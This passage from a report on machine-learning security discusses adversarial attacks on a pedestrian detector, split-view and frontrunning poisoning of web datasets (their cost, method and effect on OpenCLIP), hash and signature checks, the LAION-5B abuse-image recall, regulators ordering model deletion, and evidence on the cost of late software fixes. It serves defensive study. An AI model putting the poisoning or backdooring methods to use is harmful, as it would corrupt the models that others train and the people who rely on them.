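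Now suppose that performance is inversely proportional to the miss rate. The miss rate may then rise only from 9.9% to 12.4%. The defended detector exceeds this limit under both attacks, with miss rates of 14.9% under the fast gradient sign method and 18.1% under DeepFool. If the baseline is instead the defended detector's own miss rate without an attack, 11.4%, the limit rises to 14.25%, and the detector still exceeds it under both attacks.

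The second definition is closer to what matters for a person crossing the road. Under the two combined attacks in the last row, the defended detector satisfies the first definition but misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the undefended detector does without an attack.

Even with the first definition, whether the defended detector passes can depend on which pedestrians are counted and which baseline is used. Zhang and colleagues also report scores for a wider group that includes smaller and more hidden people. Without an attack, the undefended detector misses 35.8% of this group, so the limit is 48.6%. The defended detector misses 49.9% under the same two attacks and fails. If the baseline is instead the defended detector's own miss rate without an attack, 38.3%, the limit rises to 50.6% and it passes.

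Zhang and colleagues say that the policy's thresholds correspond to their experimental results, so meeting them is not independent evidence that the detector is safe enough. For a meaningful test, a team would have to choose the measure, the baseline and the group of pedestrians before seeing any results.

### What the experiment could not measure

Zhang and colleagues chose both the attacks and the defences, and acknowledge that their attacks do not cover every threat. They trained the detector against PGD but tested it with the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. They did not test a backdoored pretrained model, although their threat model lists one, nor did they test encryption, access controls or most of the other measures in the framework. They warn that settings chosen for this detector could be counterproductive elsewhere.

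They report one score for each condition and don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, so some of the differences may be chance. For example, the undefended detector missed 42.8% of small pedestrians under the fast gradient sign attack alone, but only 38.9% when the training data was also poisoned.

The study compares early defences with no defences. This shows what the four defences cost, but not how adding them later would change that cost. The main gap is that nobody trained an ordinary detector, found its weakness and then added the same defences.

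The training times that Shafahi and colleagues list allow a rough estimate of the extra time needed when only adversarial training is added late. A team that plans for adversarial training with seven attack steps needs 5,418 minutes. A team that first completes an ordinary 780-minute run and then starts again needs 6,198 minutes, or 14% more. With the faster method, the totals are 785 and 1,565 minutes, so the late team needs about twice as long. Fine-tuning the finished model might take less time than starting again, but it might also leave the model easier to attack.

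## Checking the lineage of image datasets collected from the web

The threat model for the pedestrian detector rated the source of the images as a high risk, but that rating was a judgement. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a web dataset an outsider could take over and what it would cost. The researchers studied ten datasets without poisoning any of them. Their paper is the main source for the current advice from the NSA and its partners on lineage validation, which means checking that the recorded chain from source to training file is complete and that each item matches its record.

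### Links whose contents change

Many of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web links. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion links, each with a caption, and the linked images take up several hundred terabytes. Curators publish links instead of images because of storage costs and concerns about copyright and privacy. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset runs a program that downloads whatever is at each link.

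A curator may have seen a husky at some address in 2021, but a team that follows the link in 2023 gets whatever the site's current owner puts there. Website owners effectively rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and every link that points to it. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later downloader see different things at the same address. The attacker can replace the pictures but can't change the captions or add links.

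To find out how many links were exposed, the researchers looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked which of the expired domains were for sale. The table gives their results for six datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
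|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired before its release. By spending about $60 a year on expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 75,000 images.

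An attack on an old dataset matters only if people still download it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each one with a "not found" message. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on their domains and those links made up at least half of its requests there. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

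The researchers also tested whether so few pictures could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, choosing only images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. They then trained OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the CLIP model that the pedestrian detector relies on. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

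The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain in Conceptual Captions 3M had a new owner and different pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They measured the exposure, the prices and the effect on a test model, but the likelihood of a real attack remains unknown.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment has little chance of reaching a training set. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and instead publishes a complete copy, or snapshot, twice a month. Because the copying follows a known schedule, an attacker can make a false edit shortly before the snapshot reaches the page, which is called frontrunning poisoning. Editors may soon correct the live article, but the snapshot keeps the false version permanently.

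Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia, because they considered doing so unethical. They used past snapshots to work out how precisely someone could predict when each article would be copied, and 18 months of editing history to measure how long corrections took. About 32% of corrections took more than an hour. From these results, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

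They expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. But the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few articles could keep trying.

The NSA and its partners repeat the main figures in their 2025 guidance, writing that about $1,000 often buys enough control of a dataset for effective poisoning, and that $60 can be enough for COYO-700M. They also write that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The 6.5% figure is an estimate, so "demonstrated" overstates the evidence, and the guidance omits the caveat about bans and editing limits.

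Both documents recommend that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order or hold each snapshot for review before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If Wikipedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, malicious edits made at the start would still be there at copying time in only about 2.5/24 of articles, so roughly 90% would be safe. A one-day hold would also let editors catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% in five minutes. Neither defence works well against edits subtle enough for reviewers to accept.

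### From the curator's hash to the training run

The defence against split-view poisoning is to record what the curator saw. Put in order, the steps that the NSA and its partners recommend are:

1. The curator computes a cryptographic hash of each picture and publishes it with the link.
2. The team that downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two differ.
3. The team signs the set of pictures it has accepted.
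4. Before every training run, the team checks the signature.
5. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the stored data for changes.

Suppose the husky team downloads four pictures. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters. Carlini and colleagues recommend the hash function SHA-256, which produces 64 characters.

| File | Curator's hash | Hash at download | Decision |
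|---|---|---|---|
| husky-1.jpg | 7c1e | 7c1e | Keep |
| husky-2.jpg | a904 | a904 | Keep |
| wolf-1.jpg | 35bd | e2f8 | Discard |
| wolf-2.jpg | 91c6 | 91c6 | Keep |

The team discards wolf-1.jpg without knowing why it changed, then lists the other three files with their hashes. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the team holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list is the one the team signed.

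A month later, an intruder replaces husky-2.jpg on the team's own disk. The new file's hash doesn't match the list, so the run stops. If the intruder also edits the list to show the new hash, the signature fails and the run still stops. To get past both checks, the intruder would need the private key. If the team itself changes a picture, for example by cropping it, the NSA and its partners advise storing the result as a new entry with the change documented, and having the person who made the change sign it.

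Published hashes help only if downloaders check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. They therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Six of the datasets they studied now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images.

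### Harmless changes fail too

Websites often recompress or resize their images, or replace them with sharper versions, and the changed images fail the hash check just as poisoned ones would.

Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 images from Conceptual Captions 3M, so they measured how many a hash check would discard. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online, leaving a third of the dataset.

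Hash checks may reject many images within months of a dataset's release. Researchers compared numerical descriptions of the images in LAION-400M and found that about 175 million, or 43%, had changed at least slightly within five months of release. They did not compare hashes, but a hash check would presumably have rejected those images. A team can limit the losses by downloading the dataset early and keeping its own signed copy, if it has the storage and the legal right to do so.

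A perceptual hash is a more forgiving test, since it is meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. Checking them would keep many harmless pictures that a stricter test would reject, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful defence.

Curators can't reliably add ordinary hashes to a dataset later unless someone kept the original images. Carlini and colleagues could publish backup hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it, and they had no original image files for LAION-400M.

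### Poisoned data that passes

A picture poisoned before the curator hashed it will pass every later hash check. Likewise, a downloader can confirm that a Wikipedia snapshot is exactly what Wikipedia published, even if it contains a false sentence that someone added just before the snapshot was taken. The NSA and its partners ask curators to certify that their datasets contain nothing malicious when published, but only "to the best of their ability".

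Lineage is harder to check for open web crawls such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, because no curator has reviewed the pages and so there is no trusted version to hash. A page may also change completely between visits for innocent reasons, so the size of a change is weak evidence of tampering.

Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for agreement between websites instead, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites at once. They did not test the idea and left the details to future work, although the agencies tell users of web crawls to rely on it in their joint guidance. The check would probably also remove a lot of good material that appears in only one place. The agencies advise organisations that cannot examine such data properly to avoid web crawls until there are better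 ways of establishing trust.

### Signed model files

A team that downloads a pretrained model usually can't check the images used to train it, but it can check that the model's files are the ones its developer released. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how. The developer hashes every file, including the weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes once. The user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

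CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because a dishonest employee could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model. CoSAI warns that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well or resists attack. If the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it, the signature can still be valid.

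A valid signature doesn't show that a file is safe to open. Some model files can run hidden code when a program loads them, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that the scanners on model-sharing sites miss some of these attacks. Their method monitors what a model does to the computer while it runs. It caught every attack they tried, but it would not reveal a backdoor that only changes the model's answers.

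Model signing has become easier since 2025. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a tool that can sign any type of model file (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

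Before these tools existed, almost nobody signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about two million changes made during 2023 to models on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing them. Only 0.1% of the changes were signed, and only 23.9% of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java software site that requires signatures, the signing rate was 97.1%. On Docker Hub, which had its own signing tool but did not require signatures, it was 1.0%. This suggests that better tools alone will not make signing common.

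Checking signatures has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) reported that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for running models, that would stop a model from starting if its hash or signature failed.

Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53%. He did not measure the overhead of verifying the signature. In his design, an attacker could also try to substitute an older version that the same developer once signed, since its signature is still valid. Specifying the exact hash that the server should expect prevents this.

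Many people also run a quantised (lower-precision) version of a model, often made by a third party, rather than the file the developer signed. The third party can sign its own file, but that signature shows only who produced the file, not whether the conversion is faithful. Checking that requires repeating the conversion and getting an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised files on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. They then tried to rebuild files from four of the collections. The published details alone did not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files, but after supplying two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight converted files exactly.

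## Provenance records and the recall of the LAION-5B dataset

Liu and Tsai could rebuild the quantised files only after supplying settings that the publishers had left out. Such details belong in a provenance record, which shows where data or a model came from, when someone obtained it and what they did to it. Hash checks at download will not catch a picture that was harmful from the start, so the team needs a provenance record to find it and to learn which models were trained on it.

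### What a record holds

Because developers may discover poisoning only after training, provision 5.2.4-2 of the ETSI standard requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. A developer who hears of a poisoning attack can then check whether its own datasets contain the affected data. But because these details are only recommended, a developer could meet the requirement without recording dates.

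A fuller record also has a hash, the licence, every change to the file and the models trained on it. An invented record for one of the husky team's pictures might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source address | dogs.example/husky-2.jpg |
| Obtained | 14 March 2026, 09:20 UTC |
| Hash when obtained | a904 |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| Changes | Cropped to a square on 15 March 2026; new hash 5d17 |
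| Used to train | Husky classifier, versions 1.0 and 1.1 |

Suppose the team learns in July that a stranger took over dogs.example on 1 March. The address and date show that the picture is suspect, and the last row lists two models trained on it. With ETSI's minimum record, the team could also identify the picture but would have to trace the models another way, perhaps through the inventory of assets and their connections that ETSI requires separately.

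When someone circulates a list of known harmful pictures, the team can compare hashes without opening any files. The team needs the hash of the original download, because cropping the picture changed its hash.

Most published documentation is less detailed. A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, including why and how its creators collected it, and a model card does the same for a model. A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for a model can include its datasets and the pretrained model it started from. A draft standard from September 2025 has templates for documenting both datasets and models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) used these templates as a reference for studying model cards.

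People usually write these documents by hand. *Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes generating a summary from what software records while a pipeline runs. No public examples existed in August 2026, so the researchers simulated fine-tuning runs for one test and used real recordings for another.

### How LAION corrected its dataset

The nonprofit LAION assembled LAION-5B, a list of image links, in 2022 and tried to filter out illegal material before releasing it. In early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues published their work on poisoning, LAION computed hashes of the images so that downloaders could detect substitutions, according to LAION (2024).

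That December, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the filters had missed images of child sexual abuse. Thiel used cryptographic and perceptual hashes to search for known images, then used classifiers and a search for similar pictures to look for possible new ones. The news site 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

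The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* found that the child abuse material in LAION-5B came from many ordinary sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Its inclusion was not an attack. The case is a well-documented example of a late correction, because developers had already trained models on the data when the problem came to light.

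LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION had learned of the report from the press only a day before publication, and complained that earlier notice would have let it act sooner.

Between February and April 2024, LAION compared its stored hashes with lists from Thiel and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

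| Date in 2024 | Source of the list | Image hashes on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION gives the total as 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million. The separate counts add up to 2,861, probably because some images were on more than one list, though LAION does not explain the difference. On 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal, LAION released Re-LAION-5B without those links.

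### What the stored hashes made possible

LAION removed the links without opening any of them, which mattered because looking at the images could have been illegal. The hashes also identified pictures that were no longer online, and LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the matching links were already dead. Nobody could have downloaded those pictures to check them, but anyone who had downloaded the dataset in 2022 might still have them.

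Only one match in LAION's log came from a web address, and the rest came from image hashes. The IWF was the only organisation that supplied hashed addresses, and LAION does not say how many, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods. Still, a record with only ETSI's minimum of a source and a date would have been of little use in this recall. In the invented takeover of dogs.example, the address and date mattered. A team that doesn't know what will go wrong therefore has reason to record the address, date and image hash.

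LAION had made the hashes to prevent poisoning, not to find illegal images. If it had waited until December 2023 to compute them, it would have had to download the images again, including the illegal ones, and could not have hashed any images whose links had died.

Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies of images that somebody has already identified. To catch others, LAION removed about 65 million more links, roughly 29,000 for every hash match, whose images an automatic filter had rated very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out about 176 million links. Even so, LAION says only that the new versions contain no suspected abuse images known to its partners as of July 2024.

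### Copies and trained models

LAION could correct its own list, but it had no control over other people's copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. LAION could not publish the 2,236 links, because that would have given people a directory of abuse images. Instead, it suggested that owners of old copies compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison does not reveal which ones are illegal. This method cleans only the copies whose owners choose to use it.

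Correcting the list did not change models already trained on the images. Developers had trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of LAION-5B. When the cleaned dataset came out, Thiel called for "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One day before the release, Runway ML had removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. Runway called this a "planned deprecation", so it may have been unrelated to the recall, although a researcher had recently asked the company why the model was still available.

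Removing the model from one website did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. In a case study for the Partnership on AI (November 2024), the child-safety group Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities. Thorn attributes the risk partly to the abuse images in the training data, but also to training on adult pornography alongside innocent pictures of children. Some offenders had also fine-tuned the models on abuse images. Removing the known abuse images before training might therefore not have prevented the misuse.

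LAION's hashes also could not show which other models had been trained on the data. Many image generators derive from LAION's data in some way, but it is not always clear which ones (Fortune, 2023). Google knew that its Imagen model did, and decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit of the dataset found pornography and racist slurs. Google therefore did not have to recall Imagen, but it had already paid to train it.

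### When regulators order a model's deletion

Nobody forced the developers of Stable Diffusion to withdraw it, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete their models in some cases of improperly obtained data.

One of the first was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face-recognition technology. The settlement, which the FTC finalized that May, required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and any models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

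The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, as the law firm Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) explains. Everalbum therefore had to delete a model even if most of its training pictures came from legitimate public datasets. The company, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022.

Mintz traces the remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Several later cases followed Everalbum's:

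- In March 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data they had collected from children without parental permission. They also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the FTC.
- The FTC's settlement with Edmodo, an education-technology company, also required deletion, according to Mintz.
- In December 2023, the FTC proposed an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face-recognition images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete theirs.
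- In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers could pay for App Store purchases. Kakao Pay had supplied data for building it in 2018 without users' consent, the regulator found (PIPC (2025) is its English announcement).

A Seoul court upheld the regulator's penalties against Kakao Pay in June 2026 (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The ruling did not concern the order to destroy Alipay's model.

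The FTC may now be using the remedy less. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of giving nearly three million users' photos to another company in breach of its privacy policy. The announced terms only prohibit misleading statements about privacy, and Law360 confirms that they do not require any data to be deleted. The recipient, Clarifai, had used the photos to train face-recognition models. It was not accused of wrongdoing, but in April it said it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted.

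Where deletion took place, the company lost at least one whole model because the correction came late, but none of these accounts gives a model's monetary value. A company that still needs the model must also pay to train a replacement on data it is allowed to use.

Regulators had legal reasons for demanding so much. An FTC commissioner argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, similarly argues that a company required to delete only the source files keeps what the model learned from them. By contrast, a team with a poisoned model needs to remove the harmful behaviour, and it can keep the model if a cheaper repair works.

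Complying with a deletion order also depends on provenance records. A company that knows which models it trained on which data can delete the affected models and keep the rest. Without that record, it may have to delete more than necessary, or may miss a model it should have deleted.

### How complete the records are

Most models on Hugging Face do not have their training data listed in a form that software can search. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, an audit from February 2026, counted 1,922,385 models and found that the metadata listed training datasets for only 7.1% of them and a base model for 29.6%. Of 3,338 datasets the audit examined, 34.7% had no README file, the usual place for a description, and 96.5% had no licence file, though some may have a licence stated elsewhere.

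In July, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reported that 38,542 of about 98,000 bills of materials (39.35%) contained dataset information. The share was 64.93% for models that cited a research paper. The overall figure is higher than in the February audit, but the July audit covered a different, smaller set of models, so the increase does not show that documentation improved.

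Naming a dataset also provides much less information than a record of each item. If a model's page names LAION-5B, the model's users know that the recall concerns them, but they do not know which pictures the developer managed to download.

Records of who labelled the data can be missing even from well-known datasets. *VIDS* (2026) scored four medical imaging datasets against its proposed standard, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three had no record of who made each annotation, when, or with what tool. The fourth described its labelling procedure but kept the individual readers anonymous. If one annotator was careless or dishonest, a hospital using the data could not identify that person's labels.

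Amazon's experience shows that missing records can be a problem even when a company finds harmful material before training. In 2025 Amazon removed 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos from web data before training its models, and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. An official there said the reports contained "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In an April letter to a US senator, Amazon (2026) said human reviewers had since confirmed only 4,376 of the items, so the filter had discarded about 250 harmless items for each confirmed one. Amazon had also sent the center web addresses for the confirmed items "where available", which suggests that it could not trace all of them.

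## Do late fixes cost more in ordinary software?

The recalls and deletion orders don't show how much delay adds to the cost of a fix, but software engineers have quoted a figure for decades. According to a popular rule, a defect that costs one dollar to fix during design costs up to 100 dollars after release. The rule is based on the delayed issue effect, the claim that a defect takes more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. Advice on securing AI also uses this idea. For example, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes it from NIST's guidance on ordinary software. The evidence for the effect is weaker than its popularity suggests.

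### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix later in a project. Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made the finding famous with a chart of the relative cost of fixing an error in each phase, which climbs steeply towards the end.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined the chart's sources. The data came from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For TRW and GTE, it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money, which could include travel and materials. The individual data points were never published, so nobody can repeat the analysis.

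Boehm later narrowed the claim. A 1980 paper had already suggested that the cost rises less on small projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) still listed the hundredfold increase first, but they added the word "often" and gave a ratio of about 5:1 for small, noncritical systems, without including the data behind it. They also argued that a good architecture can greatly reduce the increase even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small, separate modules. Their example is a million-line missile-defence system in which, according to Menzies and colleagues, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to the implementation and tests.

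### The chart credited to IBM

Many articles cite a different set of figures, credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In these figures, an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, author of *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, tried to find the study behind the figures.

The figures trace back to a best-selling textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites IBM course notes from 1981. In *Pressman Ratios*, Bossavit suggests that Pressman heard the figures from an instructor at an IBM training course, and that the instructor may have taken them from another source. On this reading, neither Pressman nor the instructor was claiming that IBM had done a study. Bossavit also found little evidence that an institute of that name had existed.

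Later authors made the source sound more reliable. A 2003 article co-written by the security consultant Andrew Jaquith called the course notes a "monograph" and did not mention Pressman. A 2006 web article by Mukesh Soni stated that the institute "has reported" the figures, but garbled them. It said that an error found after release costs up to 100 times as much to fix as one found in the maintenance phase, which also comes after release. Bossavit found that wording on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly articles.

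Nobody can check these ratios, though they may still be right. Other versions have similar problems. *The citations game*, by Bossavit, discusses figures that put the cost of fixing an average defect at $139 at the requirements stage and $14,102 in maintenance. Bossavit calls the idea of an "average" defect absurd. Menzies and colleagues examined a 2004 NASA report that listed nine "studies" of the effect. Only one, Boehm's book, had real data from multiple projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples.

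People still make this claim. Synopsys' *cost to fix bugs during each sdlc phase* repeats the IBM figures to promote early security work, and *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) states that fixing a vulnerability after deployment costs 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it during coding. When Wilson (2021) reviewed the work of Menzies and colleagues, all four undergraduate textbooks on Wilson's shelf taught that the cost rises exponentially.

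### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, and believed theirs was the largest such study to date. The projects, mostly in the United States and Mexico, included banking systems, web shops, medical devices and aviation software. They were fairly small, with a median duration of 61 days and a median team of six. The median size, where teams recorded it, was about 4,200 lines of new or changed code.

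All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in which developers time their own work with a stopwatch tool. Developers recorded each defect's type and the phases in which it was introduced and removed. A defect was anything in the product that needed correcting after its author had finished it, including typing errors found in review. Trained coaches checked the records before sending them to the SEI.

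To compare effort, the researchers divided the total working time spent on a task that removed defects by the number of defects removed. If three people spend 30 minutes each reviewing a design and find nine defects, the effort is 10 minutes per defect. This includes the time spent looking for defects as well as correcting them.

They then grouped the defects by the phase in which they were introduced. Within each group, they compared the times for every removal phase with at least 30 defects. They treated two phases as different only if the difference passed a statistical test at 99% confidence and was not trivially small. The table gives some of the median times in minutes.

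| Defect entered during | Earliest removal phase reported | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the project | 10 (design inspection) | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 (requirements review) | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 (requirements review) | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 (design review) | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 (code review) | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit tests check single components, integration tests check whether the components work together, and system tests check the whole product. The only difference that passed both statistical tests was that planning errors took three times as long to resolve in unit testing as in requirements review. The time taken by the slowest fixes did not rise dramatically either. For requirements errors, the 90th percentile (the time that only a tenth of fixes exceeded) tripled from 42 minutes in requirements review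 to 126 in system testing. Boehm's chart, by contrast, shows a fortyfold increase by acceptance testing, which comes before delivery.

Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effort did not rise consistently or substantially. That is a fair verdict on the hundredfold claim, but it does not mean that delay added no effort. In all four groups with data from integration testing, the median fix time was 40% to 154% higher in that phase than in the earliest one. Fix times varied so much that a moderate increase could easily fail the statistical tests. The planning errors even meet the researchers' definition of "very much more" effort, which requires a phase to take longer than all the earlier ones combined, since 24 minutes is more than 8 plus 11.

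### Why the rise might be missing

Menzies and colleagues offer five possible explanations and say that all of them need testing. The effect may be a relic of older technology. It may appear only on some projects, or only on very large ones. Modern development methods, in which teams expect to revise earlier work, may have reduced it. Tools that make it easier to reorganise a large program may also have reduced it.

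The choice of teams may also matter. The Team Software Process emphasizes early reviews, and these teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Less disciplined teams might let more serious errors through. The four researchers disclose that two of them worked for the SEI, which promotes the process. They do not claim that the result applies to teams using other methods.

The study's largest gap is that its data stop at delivery, so it cannot test the best-known part of the claim, that a defect becomes far more expensive once customers have the product. The researchers reply that earlier papers reported steep increases even before delivery, and that their own data show none. This counts against a smooth exponential curve, but the cost could still jump at release.

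The study also did not take severity into account. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Because each defect was fixed only once, the study compares different defects found at different times. A mistake that survives until system testing may have been harder to find or fix from the start. That would exaggerate the effect of delay, which makes the small increases more striking.

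### Minutes per fix in safety-critical software

A later SEI report did find a clear increase in fix times. Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, studied 35 projects at three organisations, all using the same process. At the organisation that made avionics software, design defects took an average of 6.1 minutes to fix in design review and 37.2 minutes in testing. Coding defects took 4.9 minutes in code review and 21.4 in testing.

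These are sixfold and fourfold increases, well above most increases in the 171 projects. They are probably higher partly because they compare averages, which a few very long fixes can raise, whereas Menzies and colleagues' table gives medians. The avionics figures also come from the time developers logged for individual defects, which leaves out much of the shared work of reviewing and testing. An early review can make each correction quick, but the review itself can still take a lot of time because people have to read everything to find the mistakes.

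The choice of measure can affect the result more than the phase does. At another of the organisations, a code-checking tool found 74 defects during acceptance testing. Developers logged about 7 minutes of fixing per defect, but dividing the whole phase's working time by the number of defects gives 149 minutes per defect.

Derek Jones, who analyses software-engineering data, looked more closely at one of the avionics projects in *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020). Of the project's 7,503 logged fixes, 72% took less than ten minutes. Fixes took slightly longer when more phases separated the mistake from its correction, but the number of phases explained only 6% of the variation in fix time. Also accounting for who made the fix raised this to 14%, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest.

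The 6% is consistent with the sixfold increase in the averages, because individual fix times vary so widely that the phase is a poor guide to how long any one fix will take. Jones (2021), in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, fitted a curve in which fix time grows with the square root of the distance. On that curve, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. Jones assumed that the phases are equally spaced, but doubts that a more sophisticated model would remove the upward trend.

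Jones also points out that the usual argument for early detection leaves out the cost of detection. Some coding mistakes show up only when the parts of a program run together. People may also be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try the software. The calculation for a threat model should therefore include the hours spent in planning meetings as well as any savings.

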